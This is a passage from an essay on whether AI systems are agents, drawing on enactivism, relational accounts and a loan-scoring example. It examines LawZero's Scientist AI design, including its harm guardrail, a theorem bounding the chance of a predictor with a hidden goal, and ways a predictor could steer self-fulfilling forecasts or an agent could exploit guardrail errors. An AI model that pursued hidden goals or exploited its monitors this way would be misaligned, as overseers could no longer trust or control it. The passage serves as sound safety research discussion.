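Training might give a model's states a meaning that does not come from users. On the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, a signal in a frog's eye represents food because frogs with that signal caught food and left offspring. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) says that, on this kind of theory, a state must have the right history of selection and be used in the right way by later parts of the system. Training also keeps what worked, and the philosopher Grindrod has argued on this basis that the words of language models refer to things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large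 Language Models* (2026) replies that even if this is right, it does not follow that the models refer to things intentionally or have mental properties. More radically, *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) drops the distinction between borrowed and unborrowed meaning for both brains and machines. It counts a system's outputs as being about a domain if a finite structure in the system generates correct answers across that domain, a definition that a pocket calculator seems to meet.

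Commitment is easier to look for than meaning. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adopts an older definition of intention as "choice with commitment". In its account, an agent with an intention has to work out how to carry it out, is limited in which other intentions it can adopt, and keeps track of whether it is succeeding. By these standards, the lender's AI agent would count as committed to getting a missing payslip if it found the applicant's address, held back the refusal letter it would otherwise have sent, and checked the mailbox three days later.

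Keshet would answer that the agent only behaves as if it had commitments, because matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists define mental states by their causes and effects, including what happens between input and output, so this objection only applies to the weaker view that matching inputs and outputs is enough. Inconsistency is better evidence for Keshet. A model's output may state in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and in another justify breaking them, with no attempt to reconcile the two. List also accepts that this kind of inconsistency counts against ascribing beliefs and desires. But it is evidence about particular systems, and would weaken if they became more consistent. Keshet needs to show that a system of this design could not have commitments.

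### Norms that come from staying alive

Enactivists explain minds through the activity of living bodies in their surroundings, and they start from what an organism has to do to go on existing. Barandiaran and Almendros rely on a definition that Barandiaran and two colleagues proposed in 2009. It sets three conditions for agency:

- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
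- Normativity: things can go well or badly for it by standards that come from its own conditions of existence.
- Interactional asymmetry: it regulates its exchange with the environment by those standards, so that it is the source of what it does.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions for agency. Its metabolism makes its own molecules, including those of the membrane that separates it from the water. Because it must keep making them or fall apart, sugar is good for it and poison is bad, regardless of what anyone thinks. It also changes its own movement to reach more sugar. A hospital patient being fed by a nurse meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the feeding is her action.

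The second condition is the main argument against the view that useful explanations reveal agency. *A Matter of Time* (2026) points out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all show stable or recurring behaviour, although the norms behind it have different origins. An observer can find a preferred state in each of them. If that were enough for agency, the thermostat would count as an agent just as the cell does, even though its target temperature matters only to the people in the room.

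Barandiaran and Almendros hold that ChatGPT fails the test of individuality because people keep it running and nothing it does sustains it. They also find it hard to say whether the individual would be the text of the conversation, the network that transforms the text, or the hardware. The network would run just as well on other hardware, and on its own it keeps no record of what it has processed. They compare the network to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

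On normativity, they argue that nothing is at stake for the system. Engineers chose the error measure used to train it, and a bad answer does not threaten its existence. They cite as evidence that a model continues past its own mistakes until someone asks about them, even though it can often find them once asked. This evidence is weaker now that coding agents correct errors unprompted, but other people still set the standard in the tests that the agents' code must pass.

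They say that language models fail the condition of interactional asymmetry only in part. A bare model only reacts to a prompt, but each word it writes becomes input for the next, and with memory, planning and tools it can partly direct its own activity.

None of this depends on how well the systems perform. Barandiaran and Almendros thought it was too early to judge whether AI agents could even operate "as if" they were agents, because small errors add up over a long task. AI agents can now handle much longer tasks, but this does not help them meet the first two conditions.

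Engineers could instead try to give a machine standards of its own. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning supplies part of what is missing, because a system can assess how it is doing over a whole course of action, although designers usually choose the reward. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes systems that monitor and regulate their own internal variables, much as a body does. It predicts that enactivists who tie autonomy to metabolism will see only an analogue of life in such a machine, while moderate enactivists will see a step towards autonomy. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) applies the 2009 conditions to a program on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, but it approaches normativity only through an economic precondition.

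Figà-Talamanca explains why an enactivist may not count an AI system as an agent even if it is designed to preserve itself. A self-driving car might head for a petrol station whenever its tank is low. Its software would be preserving the car, and itself only because it depends on the car. A program that had to pay for its own computing time, and stopped for good when the money ran out, would come closer to meeting the enactivist's standard. An enactivist could still say that stopping would not be bad for the program.

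The conditions also have to fit people, and a loan officer who refuses an application is not keeping herself alive. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that norms can also come from a network of habits that sustains itself as a person acts on it. For example, someone who thinks of himself as a philosopher struggles to get a paragraph right because being a philosopher is part of who he is. This also explains the loan officer's standards, but it ties norms less closely to metabolism, which makes it harder to say why a program could not acquire self-sustaining habits. Barandiaran and Almendros do not rule this out, and they leave open the possibility that new forms of agency may emerge in digital systems.

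### A history that changes the agent

*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (van Lier, 2023) proposes a test that does not depend on life: an agent is something that things can be "up to". It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) turns this idea into a threshold. Three things must always influence what an agent does and which goals it forms: its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways of acting that it has and can extend), and its environment. The agent's actions and goals must change these in turn.

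Some who argue that AI systems are not agents accept that an agent's first goals can come from outside, since evolution or a designer has to supply them. But they hold that an agent develops further goals along the way. A capuchin monkey that learns to get food by cracking things open with a stone may start trying to crack whatever it finds. Someone who knows capuchins can therefore predict the range of things this monkey might do, but not exactly what it will do, because that depends on its experience.

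Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, though they found the parts of an agent in two existing systems. Boiko and colleagues built Coscientist around the model GPT-4. It could search the web, read manuals, run code and operate laboratory equipment, and it carried out chemical reactions from a short instruction. But it had only those four tools, and it started afresh after each experiment.

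The other system was a simulated town by Park and colleagues. Each character kept a record of what it had done, drew conclusions from it, such as "I like music", and planned its day accordingly. One character, instructed to hold a Valentine's party, invited nine others, and three of them invited more. Those who accepted changed their plans. The characters had a history but could act only inside the simulation, and Park and colleagues compared them to animated Disney characters.

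An agent that keeps notes between tasks and writes its own tools combines the two designs. Some of the 2024 premises fail for it and others hold:

| Premise about models in 2024 | For an agent with memory and tools |
|---|---|
| The system starts afresh after each task | Fails if the program code around the model saves notes and supplies them next time |
| It has a fixed set of tools | Fails if the agent can write programs and keep them for later |
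| It can consider only a limited amount of text | Holds, though limits have risen; the system must pick which notes to reread and can pick the wrong ones |
| Developers prescribe what it learns | Holds for training, but less so for notes that the model writes itself |
| Experience in use does not change the network | Generally holds: the weights stay fixed between rounds of training, so the history is in the notes |
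| People set its task | Holds, but it leaves open whether the agent forms lasting goals of its own |

Suppose the lender installs the same AI agent at two branches. The one in a port town finds that ferry crews are paid irregularly, records this, and starts asking them for a year of bank statements instead of a month. Eventually the two agents treat identical applicants differently because of what each has encountered. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would have to take such a system seriously as a candidate for agency, and they expected systems that met their conditions to appear soon. But the port-town agent has found a better way to pursue the lender's goal of limiting defaults, not a new goal.

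The threshold has its own difficulties. A clerk could copy the notes from one branch to the other in a second, and it is unclear whether the second agent would then have the first one's history or just its files. A person with severe amnesia can still act, though she cannot remember much of her past. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also deny that single-celled organisms are agents, because their reactions depend on their kind and not on what they have individually learned. The bacterium, which enactivists treat as a model agent, therefore fails this test, while a program with good notes comes much closer to passing it. Critics who agree that today's AI systems are not agents may thus disagree about which improvements would change that.

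### Agency as a relation between people

All these tests examine the system itself. In *Agents without Agency*, a 2025 conference paper, Timaite and Castelle think this is the wrong place to look for agency. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people ascribe to one another when they hold one another accountable. They distinguish flexibility, the capacity to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose and foresee how others will react, from accountability, which involves praise, blame, rights and duties. They compared six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research and found control and design in all of them, but accountability in only one. In their view, the other five left out what makes something an agent.

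Some argue that a system is an agent only if people consistently treat it as answerable for what it does, and that people do not treat today's AI systems this way. They suggest asking users whether they would blame an AI system for a failure, or accept a gift from it and feel obliged to give something back. If the questions sound absurd, the system is not yet an agent. It could become one through custom or law, much as California has both granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars.

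This account works best where many people contribute to one result. A refusal by the lender's software depends on the managers' policy, a credit agency's data and the company that trained the model. Calling the software "the agent" draws attention away from all of them, and Timaite and Castelle warn that companies have an interest in that. They also reject the sociologist Bruno Latour's broader view that anything that makes a difference, even a door closer, is an actor, because spreading agency so widely can hide who has power and who should be held responsible.

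But if agency is only an ascription, it is hard to see how anyone could ascribe it wrongly. Timaite and Castelle compare researchers who find deception in language models to witch-doctors who use divination to uncover a hidden cause. The comparison suggests that the researchers are mistaken, not merely that their customs are different. People can also withhold recognition wrongly. For centuries, English law prevented most married women from making contracts, but they were still agents. Timaite and Castelle could reply that others still praised and blamed these women in daily life, but it seems more natural to say that people blamed them because the women could act.

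One supporting argument is that blaming a model is pointless because it cannot keep learning after training. This argument is now weaker, because an AI agent that saves a correction and follows it next time does respond to criticism, though this is still far from owing anyone an explanation.

Figà-Talamanca, who compared AI systems to the arms of an octopus, also describes them as scaffolds. In the philosophy of mind, a scaffold is anything in people's surroundings that helps them think or decide, such as a written list. The term does not refer here to the program code around a model. AI systems are unusual scaffolds because they change their behaviour without further instructions, and people may dispute who controls them and whose purposes they serve. A social media site's recommender system finds posts for a user and also collects information about her for the company. Similarly, the lender's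 recommending software helps the loan officer judge a file and helps her managers make sure she judges it their way.

Software can support a person even more closely by contributing while they are still forming an intention. Barandiaran and Almendros call this "midtended" agency. For example, a loan officer types half a sentence of a refusal letter and the program completes it. She keeps the ending because it is what she would have said, or perhaps because it is already on the screen. The letter feels like hers, although she did not write all of it.

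The software is harder to see as a scaffold when it handles the whole application and there is no officer to support. Figà-Talamanca argues that we can describe a sailor's work as purposeful without considering the ship, but can describe a compass or an AI system that way only by considering its users. This is plausible for the compass, but someone who reads the log of an AI agent that asks for a payslip, waits and asks again can tell what it is trying to get without knowing who runs it. Figà-Talamanca's remaining objection is that the agent does not generate the goals it pursues. He allows that a group of AI systems working together might one day both generate and pursue goals.

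### What the dispute turns on

Some of the disagreement is about what "agent" means. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models with the right extensions may already deserve the name "autonomous agent", if it means an automatic system that efficiently carries out many tasks in sequence. In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) use "agentic" for AI that gives the impression of pursuing goals by itself, and "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, so far only organisms. An enactivist and a software company could then agree that the lender's program is agentic but not agential. The dispute over the relational account is also partly verbal, since people who disagree about whether an unaccountable system can be an agent may still agree that nobody holds it accountable.

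Knowing more about the systems would settle other disagreements. A model might favour "refuse" because it has compared outcomes, or for some other reason. An AI agent might keep or drop a plan when its instructions are reworded. Its notes might lead it to new goals, or only to better ways of reaching the old ones. Keshet's claim that models follow statistical patterns instead of reasons depends on facts like these, as does van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's verdict. Researchers can establish some of these facts through experiments that look for plans inside a model.

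If the experiments showed that the lender's AI agent compares outcomes, keeps its commitments and revises its goals, enactivists would still deny that it was an agent if nothing it did kept it in existence. Keshet might deny it too, depending on what makes a state meaningful for the system itself. If that requires experience, as the remark that a thermometer does not experience temperature suggests, the answer depends on whether the agent is conscious. Further tests of how it handles applications would not settle either point, because the two sides would still disagree about whether agency requires life or consciousness.

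The definition of a decider does not require it to be alive or to feel anything, so a lender does not have to settle whether its software is or does. Whether the software decides who gets a loan depends mainly on how it arrives at "grant" or "refuse".

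## Whether prediction can be separated from decision

Suppose the lender earns 1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 9,000 on a default. If p is the probability of default, the expected profit on a loan is

(1 − p) × 1,000 − p × 9,000 = 1,000 − 10,000p

so lending pays as long as p is below 10%. If a default cost 19,000 instead, the expected profit would be 1,000 − 20,000p, and the limit would fall to 5%. In general, a lender that gains G from a repaid loan and loses L from a default should lend if p is below G / (G + L).

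| Probability of default | Expected profit if a default costs 9,000 | Expected profit if a default costs 19,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 700: grant | 400: grant |
| 7% | 300: grant | −400: refuse |
| 12% | −200: refuse | −1,400: refuse |

The lender accepts an applicant with a 7% risk of default under one valuation and refuses her under the other, although the prediction is the same. More data about past borrowers would improve the estimate of that risk but not settle how bad a default is. One lender might count only the money it loses and arrive at 9,000. Another might add 10,000 for the harm to the borrower, who may lose her home.

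*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) similarly separates goals from beliefs. A drone's goal determines whether it delivers a pizza or a bomb, but even the pizza drone is dangerous if its beliefs are wrong, for example if its map shows a motorway where the customer's house should be.

In the lender's arithmetic, the software supplies p and the managers supply G and L. It is less clear that a system could answer hard questions about almost anything and still leave the value judgments to people. Training might give it preferences of its own, or people might rely on its predictions so heavily that the predictions determine the decision. The European Union's highest court has already ruled that a credit score can itself be a decision.

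### Oracles and tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "oracle" for an AI system that only answers questions. In a 2012 paper with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, he considered how people could keep control of an oracle much more intelligent than humans. Such an oracle could still influence the world because people would act on its answers.

In the same year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. The essayist Gwern Branwen later replied that agents would outperform tools in practice because they don't have to wait for someone to act on each answer. Agents can also become better at thinking by choosing which data to collect and which calculations to run.

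Scientist AI is a current version of the idea. It is a design by LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. Earlier work on oracles mostly tried to contain a finished superintelligence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes training a predictor so that it is very unlikely to develop any preferences.

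### How Scientist AI is meant to work

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues base agency on three pillars, while Chai and Railton list seven capacities. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes and favour behaviour that leads to them. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. LawZero wants a system with high intelligence, few affordances and no goals.

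On this account even a classifier can have a preference, if its makers artificially give one class double weight. Suppose the lender trains its scoring software to treat errors about defaults as twice as important as errors about repaid loans. Under the usual logarithmic measure of error, the best score for an applicant with a true risk of p is then

q = 2p / (1 + p)

so an applicant with a risk of 7% gets a score of about 13%. A loan officer who applies the 10% limit to this score will refuse him, just as she would if a default cost 18,000. Part of the valuation is now inside a number that she takes for a prediction.

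To avoid hidden preferences of this kind, LawZero would start with the training data. If an applicant writes on a form that he earns 3,000 a month, an ordinary language model learns from the sentence as written. LawZero would instead record that the applicant made this claim on this form and date, which is true even if he lied. Bengio and colleagues call this contextualisation. They would state something as plain fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven result.

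The predictor then has to explain why the records say what they do, and when a record contains a claim, one possible explanation it must consider is that the claim is true. A user could therefore ask either how likely the applicant was to write "3,000" or how likely he is to earn that amount. If people filled the internet with statements that the Earth is flat, the predictor should learn more about those people without assigning a higher probability to the Earth being flat.

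The predictor is trained to estimate the probability of any statement y in a context x, given the whole dataset D. In principle, one would start with many possible explanations of the world, give simpler ones more weight, raise the weight of those that fit D, and take the weighted average of their predictions. Statisticians call the result a Bayesian posterior. Nobody can compute it exactly for such a large range of statements, so a neural network approximates it. Another network, the Explainer, can suggest intermediate statements for the predictor to evaluate, such as the steps of a proof.

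LawZero also restricts how the predictor learns. *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazil footballer who wants to predict the World Cup result. He could predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. To remove the incentive to make predictions come true, training must never reward or select a predictor because of what happens after someone uses its answers. LawZero calls this consequence invariance.

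The lender could train such a predictor on its archive of old loans, because the predictor's outputs cannot change them. It could not deploy five versions for a month and keep the most profitable one, or even the most accurate one, because either test might favour a version that influences borrowers. But it could add the month's results to the archive as ordinary records and train a new predictor on the enlarged archive. The predictor may also forecast the consequences of its own answers, as long as training does not reward it for bringing them about.

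Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates how likely a specified harm is if the answer goes out and how likely it is if the system stays silent. This check is the guardrail. It compares the two risks by their log-odds:

increase in risk = ln(r₁ / (1 − r₁)) − ln(r₀ / (1 − r₀))

where r₁ is the risk with the answer and r₀ the risk without it. If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance that the procedure works at 55%, and the chance that releasing this figure will cause serious harm at 30%. If the risk without the answer were 1%, the increase would be about 3.7, and the user would get no number.

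The scaffold around the predictor runs the check and any searches or tools. Bengio and colleagues require every choice in the scaffold to follow explicit criteria that people can audit. For the lender, this would mean keeping G, L and the limit in code that a manager can read and change. The design does not specify what the values should be. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said that society should decide what counts as right and wrong, preferably democratically.

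### The safety theorem of July 2026

Training could still produce a predictor with a hidden goal by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a limit that the designers set. They group predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. Their theorem states that, at every step of training,

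probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at the start of training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. For example, if one predictor in a trillion were dangerous in every band and training multiplied this share by at most a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

In each band, the dangerous share before training is at most R, and training multiplies it by at most C, so the share after training is at most C × R. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C × R. The assumption that C and R are small is the part that needs defending.

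Bengio compares agency to winning at Go. If only one move in a hundred is good enough, a player who moves at random has a chance of 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, of making a hundred good moves in a row. A predictor would likewise have to make many coordinated errors to pursue a difficult harmful goal. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. It would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users before serious harm resulted. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

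The figure is meant only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. But a single misconception, such as a learned belief that flattery never harms anyone, could cause all 10,000 errors. Dangerous predictors would then be far more common than the calculation suggests. Random networks also almost never predict well, so we would learn little about how many good predictors are dangerous by drawing networks at random.

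The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal that points towards harm. This is a reason to expect that training will not search for dangerous predictors, but it might still favour them by accident if they share a feature it rewards. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

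The wider safety argument also assumes that the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. Even an honest posterior can miss a danger if the data contain too little about it, and many releases that are each acceptable could add up to serious harm. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, attempts to trick the system, interactions between predictors, or agents built on top of a predictor. A predictor might also fail to report something it could infer. Bengio thinks the guardrail can allow for this by treating uncertainty as a reason not to act.

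The theorem supports a design that no one has yet shown to work. The July paper reports no experiments, and it gives requirements for contextualisation but no completed algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), also from July, only proposes tests of the assumptions. Bengio and colleagues do not want to start from an existing language model, although they think experiments with one could provide evidence. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany. According to Be Giant's November article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

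### Predictions that change what they predict

A lender's predictions can affect whether its borrowers repay. Suppose it charges a higher interest rate to anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10%. A certain applicant has a 7% risk at the normal rate and a 14% risk at the higher one, because the extra interest makes the loan harder to repay. If the lender predicts 7%, he gets the normal rate and the prediction is correct. Predicting 14% would also be correct, since he would then be charged the higher rate. The lender can't choose between the two predictions on accuracy alone, though the applicant would much rather have the lower one.

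Researchers call this performative prediction. Bengio and colleagues ask that a released prediction q satisfy

q = Q(y | the system releases q)

where Q is the predictor's estimate of the probability of y. In the example, both 7% and 14% meet the condition. In other cases no number does. If the lender instead gave everyone with a score above 10% a debt adviser, who reduced this applicant's risk from 14% to 6%, then a score of 14% would bring in the adviser and prove too high, while a score of 6% would leave him without help and prove too low. The scaffold would then release the number that comes closest to meeting the condition. Here that is 10%, which is four percentage points too low.

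When several forecasts meet the condition, a predictor with a hidden goal could steer events by choosing between them, while remaining accurate. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. Within limits, the true probability of an upward move becomes whatever the predictor publishes. The predictor could therefore drive the number towards +5 by making "up" more likely below 5 and "down" more likely above it.

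The formal definition of consequence invariance uses symmetry to rule out a one-sided pull towards an outcome such as +5. If swapping up and down leaves the prior probabilities unchanged, the predictor's answers must have the same symmetry, so any pull towards +5 needs an equal pull towards −5. A pull towards 0 is still possible, because the swap leaves 0 where it is. Bengio and colleagues also require this symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained predictor will make asymmetric errors.

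During training, LawZero would ask what would happen if the system gave a particular answer, regardless of which answer it will actually give. The lender could likewise ask for the risk at each interest rate and then decide which rate to offer. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem. If it can be solved, performative prediction does not make it impossible to separate prediction from decision. But a rule for choosing between 7% and 14% is a decision about the applicant, even if it looks like a technical detail of the scoring software.

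### Human text and human aims

A system that predicts human text learns how people pursue their aims in writing. If a letter begins with a salesman pleading for one more chance, the most likely continuation is more pleading. A language model can write that continuation without wanting anything, but if a scaffold sends the letter, it puts the same pressure on the reader as a letter from a real salesman. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a language model is not goal-directed when it only models its training text, but that a scaffold, training to follow instructions, or reinforcement learning can easily make it goal-directed.

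Suppose a lender trains a model on thirty years of loan officers' notes. For a new file, the model predicts what an officer would have written, including any dislike of applicants from certain neighbourhoods. If the lender treats that prediction as advice, it adopts the officers' preferences along with their knowledge. With contextualised data, the model would learn only that an officer called an applicant unreliable, and would have to estimate separately whether the applicant was in fact unreliable.

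This only works if "the applicant is unreliable" keeps its ordinary meaning inside the predictor. Outside science and mathematics, most of the data would be records of what people said, with few plain facts to check them against. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the ordinary meaning anyway, because one fact can explain many different statements, but they treat this as an assumption that needs testing. When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said he could not completely rule out that the meaning of such statements would drift. If it did, "he will default" might come to mean "an officer would say that he will default", and the probability given to the lender would reflect the old prejudices.

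Imitation is therefore a good reason not to assume that an ordinary language model only predicts. The objection is weaker for Scientist AI, which is meant to avoid imitation, but LawZero has not yet shown that contextualisation prevents imitation on real data.

### A predictor inside a loop

A short program can turn a predictor into a decider. For each available action a, it asks the predictor how likely each outcome o would be, and calculates

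value of a = Σₒ Q(o | a) × V(o)

where V(o) is the value that someone has assigned to the outcome. It then carries out the action with the highest value. The lender's arithmetic is a small case of this, with granting and refusing as the actions. If the program runs again after every change in the world, it can pursue a goal over many steps, although the predictor inside it still only answers questions.

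Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a scaffold combining their predictor with an untrusted agent may itself be an agent, even if the predictor is not. Fornasiere and colleagues likewise allow the part that generates ideas to be misleading or self-serving, as long as a neutral estimator judges what it produces. They compare this to a proof, which a careful checker can verify without trusting the person who wrote it.

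If the guardrail wrongly approves one in 10,000 harmful actions, an agent that searches through enough actions may find one that it approves. Bengio says that agents would also need to be designed not to exploit the guardrail's mistakes, which is part of the work still to do.

The guardrail also needs a safe option to fall back on. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding a prediction is the cautious choice, and they say that cases where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis. Refusing a loan, for example, can do harm if the applicant needs the money for urgent repairs and may lose her home without it. Someone has to weigh that harm against the harm that would result if she didn't repay the loan.

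A loop like this relies on the difference between prediction and decision, since changing V changes the action while Q stays the same. It also shows that a lender cannot call its whole system a predictor just because one component is. In practice, the separation lets managers find the value of a default in the code and change it from 9,000 to 19,000 without retraining anything.

### The pressure to build agents

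Even if the separation works, companies may not want to keep it. Suppose the lender receives 600 applications a day and an officer needs ten minutes to decide on each one. That is 100 hours of work, enough for about a dozen officers. The software produces the scores in seconds, so the officers visibly account for nearly all of the delay. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect more generally that tasks that still need humans would become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

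Levine makes the same point about competition. A trading bot may outperform a human trader even though its creators cannot explain why it is profitable, and over time firms that delegate to such systems push out those that do not. This supports Gwern's prediction about tools and agents, as does the wide use of AI agents today. But the argument is about what companies are likely to build, and it does not show that a capable predictor must have goals.

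LawZero's plans take account of the market. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, its immediate goal is a guardrail for existing models, and one staff member hopes to work with companies such as Cohere. A guardrail lets companies keep their agents. But a company could then face pressure to loosen the threshold for blocking actions, because every blocked action delays the company or loses it a sale, and it may be free to choose a less cautious setting.

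### Choosing as a kind of predicting

Some researchers doubt that prediction and choice are different activities. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference describes organisms as reducing surprise, defined as −ln P(o), where P(o) is the probability that the organism's model assigned to what it observed. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) explains that an agent can reduce surprise by changing its model to fit the world or by changing the world to fit its model. For example, a person who expects to be warm and finds herself cold can accept that the room is cold or light a fire.

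On this view, a preference is a kind of expectation that the agent acts to fulfil. The lender's software might "expect" a default rate of 3% and refuse more and more applicants until the rate fell to that level. Both its estimates and its refusals would then reduce the gap between expectation and observation.

Anscombe's distinction still applies, however. The software should revise its estimate that an applicant has a 7% risk of default when the evidence changes. But if it expects a default rate of 3% and defaults rise to 5%, it keeps the 3% figure and refuses more people to bring the rate back down. Both numbers can count as predictions under the theory, but the lender still has to know which numbers the software will revise to fit the evidence and which it will act to maintain.

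Active inference weakens the argument that a system must be harmless because it only tries to predict well. The footballer who throws the game to make his prediction come true is also trying to predict well. But active inference also helps explain why LawZero puts so much weight on training. A predictor that can improve only by changing its model gains nothing from changing the world to fit its predictions. The theory would be a serious problem for Scientist AI if it showed that no intelligent system can learn without acting on the world, but the two ways of reducing surprise do not by themselves imply that.

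### Why capable agents must contain a predictor

Researchers have long disagreed about whether an agent needs a model of its surroundings or can manage with learned reactions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment.

Richens and colleagues showed that if an agent comes close enough to the best possible performance on every goal in a large set, one can reconstruct from its choices the probabilities of what happens next in its environment. They define an agent as a policy that takes in a goal and the current state and returns an action. They assume that the agent can observe the state fully and that the environment is a Markov process, in which those probabilities depend only on the current state and the action.

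The idea resembles learning what someone believes by offering her bets. Suppose an agent at the lender can aim either for at most k defaults in the next 100 loans of a certain type or for more than k. If it cares only about meeting whichever target it picks, it will prefer "more than k" when k is small and switch to "at most k" as k grows. The value of k at which it switches shows roughly how many defaults it expects. Goals that require longer planning reveal more. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) reports that the original method's error is proportional to 1/√n, where n measures the depth of the goals, so goals four times as deep halve the error. The paper also extends the result to less general agents and to environments that the agent cannot fully observe.

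*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for anything from a simulator to a program that generates video. In the theorem, the term means a set of probabilities that someone can recover from the agent's behaviour. The agent need not store these probabilities in a separate part, and they need not cover every feature of the world.

The theorem shows that a capable agent must be able to predict, but it leaves open whether a system can predict well without being an agent. It is therefore compatible with LawZero's project. The theorem is harder to reconcile with the hope of keeping agents safe by keeping them ignorant of how the world works, since an agent that can achieve many goals must have learned a good deal about it.

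It also suggests that if the lender replaces a score and a cut-off with a single trained agent, the effect of changing the cost of a default could become harder to predict. If the agent is general enough, its behaviour must contain information about who is likely to default, but it may not represent the cost of a default separately. In the original arithmetic, a manager could raise that cost to 19,000 and know that the limit would fall to 5%. With the trained agent, she could write the new figure into its instructions, but she would have to test whether it now refused the applicant with a 7% risk.

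## Experiments on goals and plans in AI models

Researchers usually test whether a model has a certain goal by comparing what it does with what would best achieve that goal. A poor match does not prove that the goal is missing, because the model may lack the skill to reach it. A good match does not prove that the model has the goal either, since a different goal or a habit from training may produce the same behaviour. Some researchers therefore correct for skill, and some look inside the network for the information that its behaviour depends on.

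### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use Dennett's intentional stance to measure how goal-directed a system is. They posit a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, and calculate how much better it predicts the system's choices than random guessing does.

Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the posited utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the prediction were that the mouse always gets the cheese, one mistake would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues instead allow for every level of skill, and at each level they assume that the choices are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, the predicted probability of an action a is then

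P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ_b exp(β × U(b))

where U(a) is the expected utility of a, the sum runs over all available actions b, and β measures how reliably the mouse picks the better one. At β = 0 it moves at random. At β = ln 2 it goes towards the cheese with probability 2 / (2 + ½), or 80%, which is the best fit here. The score is the average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual choices, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

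0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always ran away from it would get the same score, because the measure captures how strongly the outcome predicts the choice, not whether the mouse likes the outcome.

When an agent's utility function is unknown, a program can search for the one that best predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a target without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, the best possible behaviour scored lower for the true goal, since an agent could more easily succeed by accident. The search still found a goal with a high score, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and so behaved as if its goal were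 to reach only those.

The measure also does not reliably distinguish final goals from the steps towards them. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent's choices affect an outcome only through an intermediate result, the agent appears at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate result as towards the outcome. For example, if the lender's AI agent can affect the year's profit only through the loans it grants, its choices cannot be stronger evidence that it aims for profit than that it aims to grant that set of loans.

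The score also depends on what researchers measure. Any program that always gives the same output for the same input is perfectly goal-directed towards producing that output, so scoring a language model against its own text would reveal nothing. The test conditions matter too. Levine points out that a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater would make a cold room colder. Someone who had only watched it with the heater might have thought it would do whatever kept the room warm.

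### Separating effort from skill

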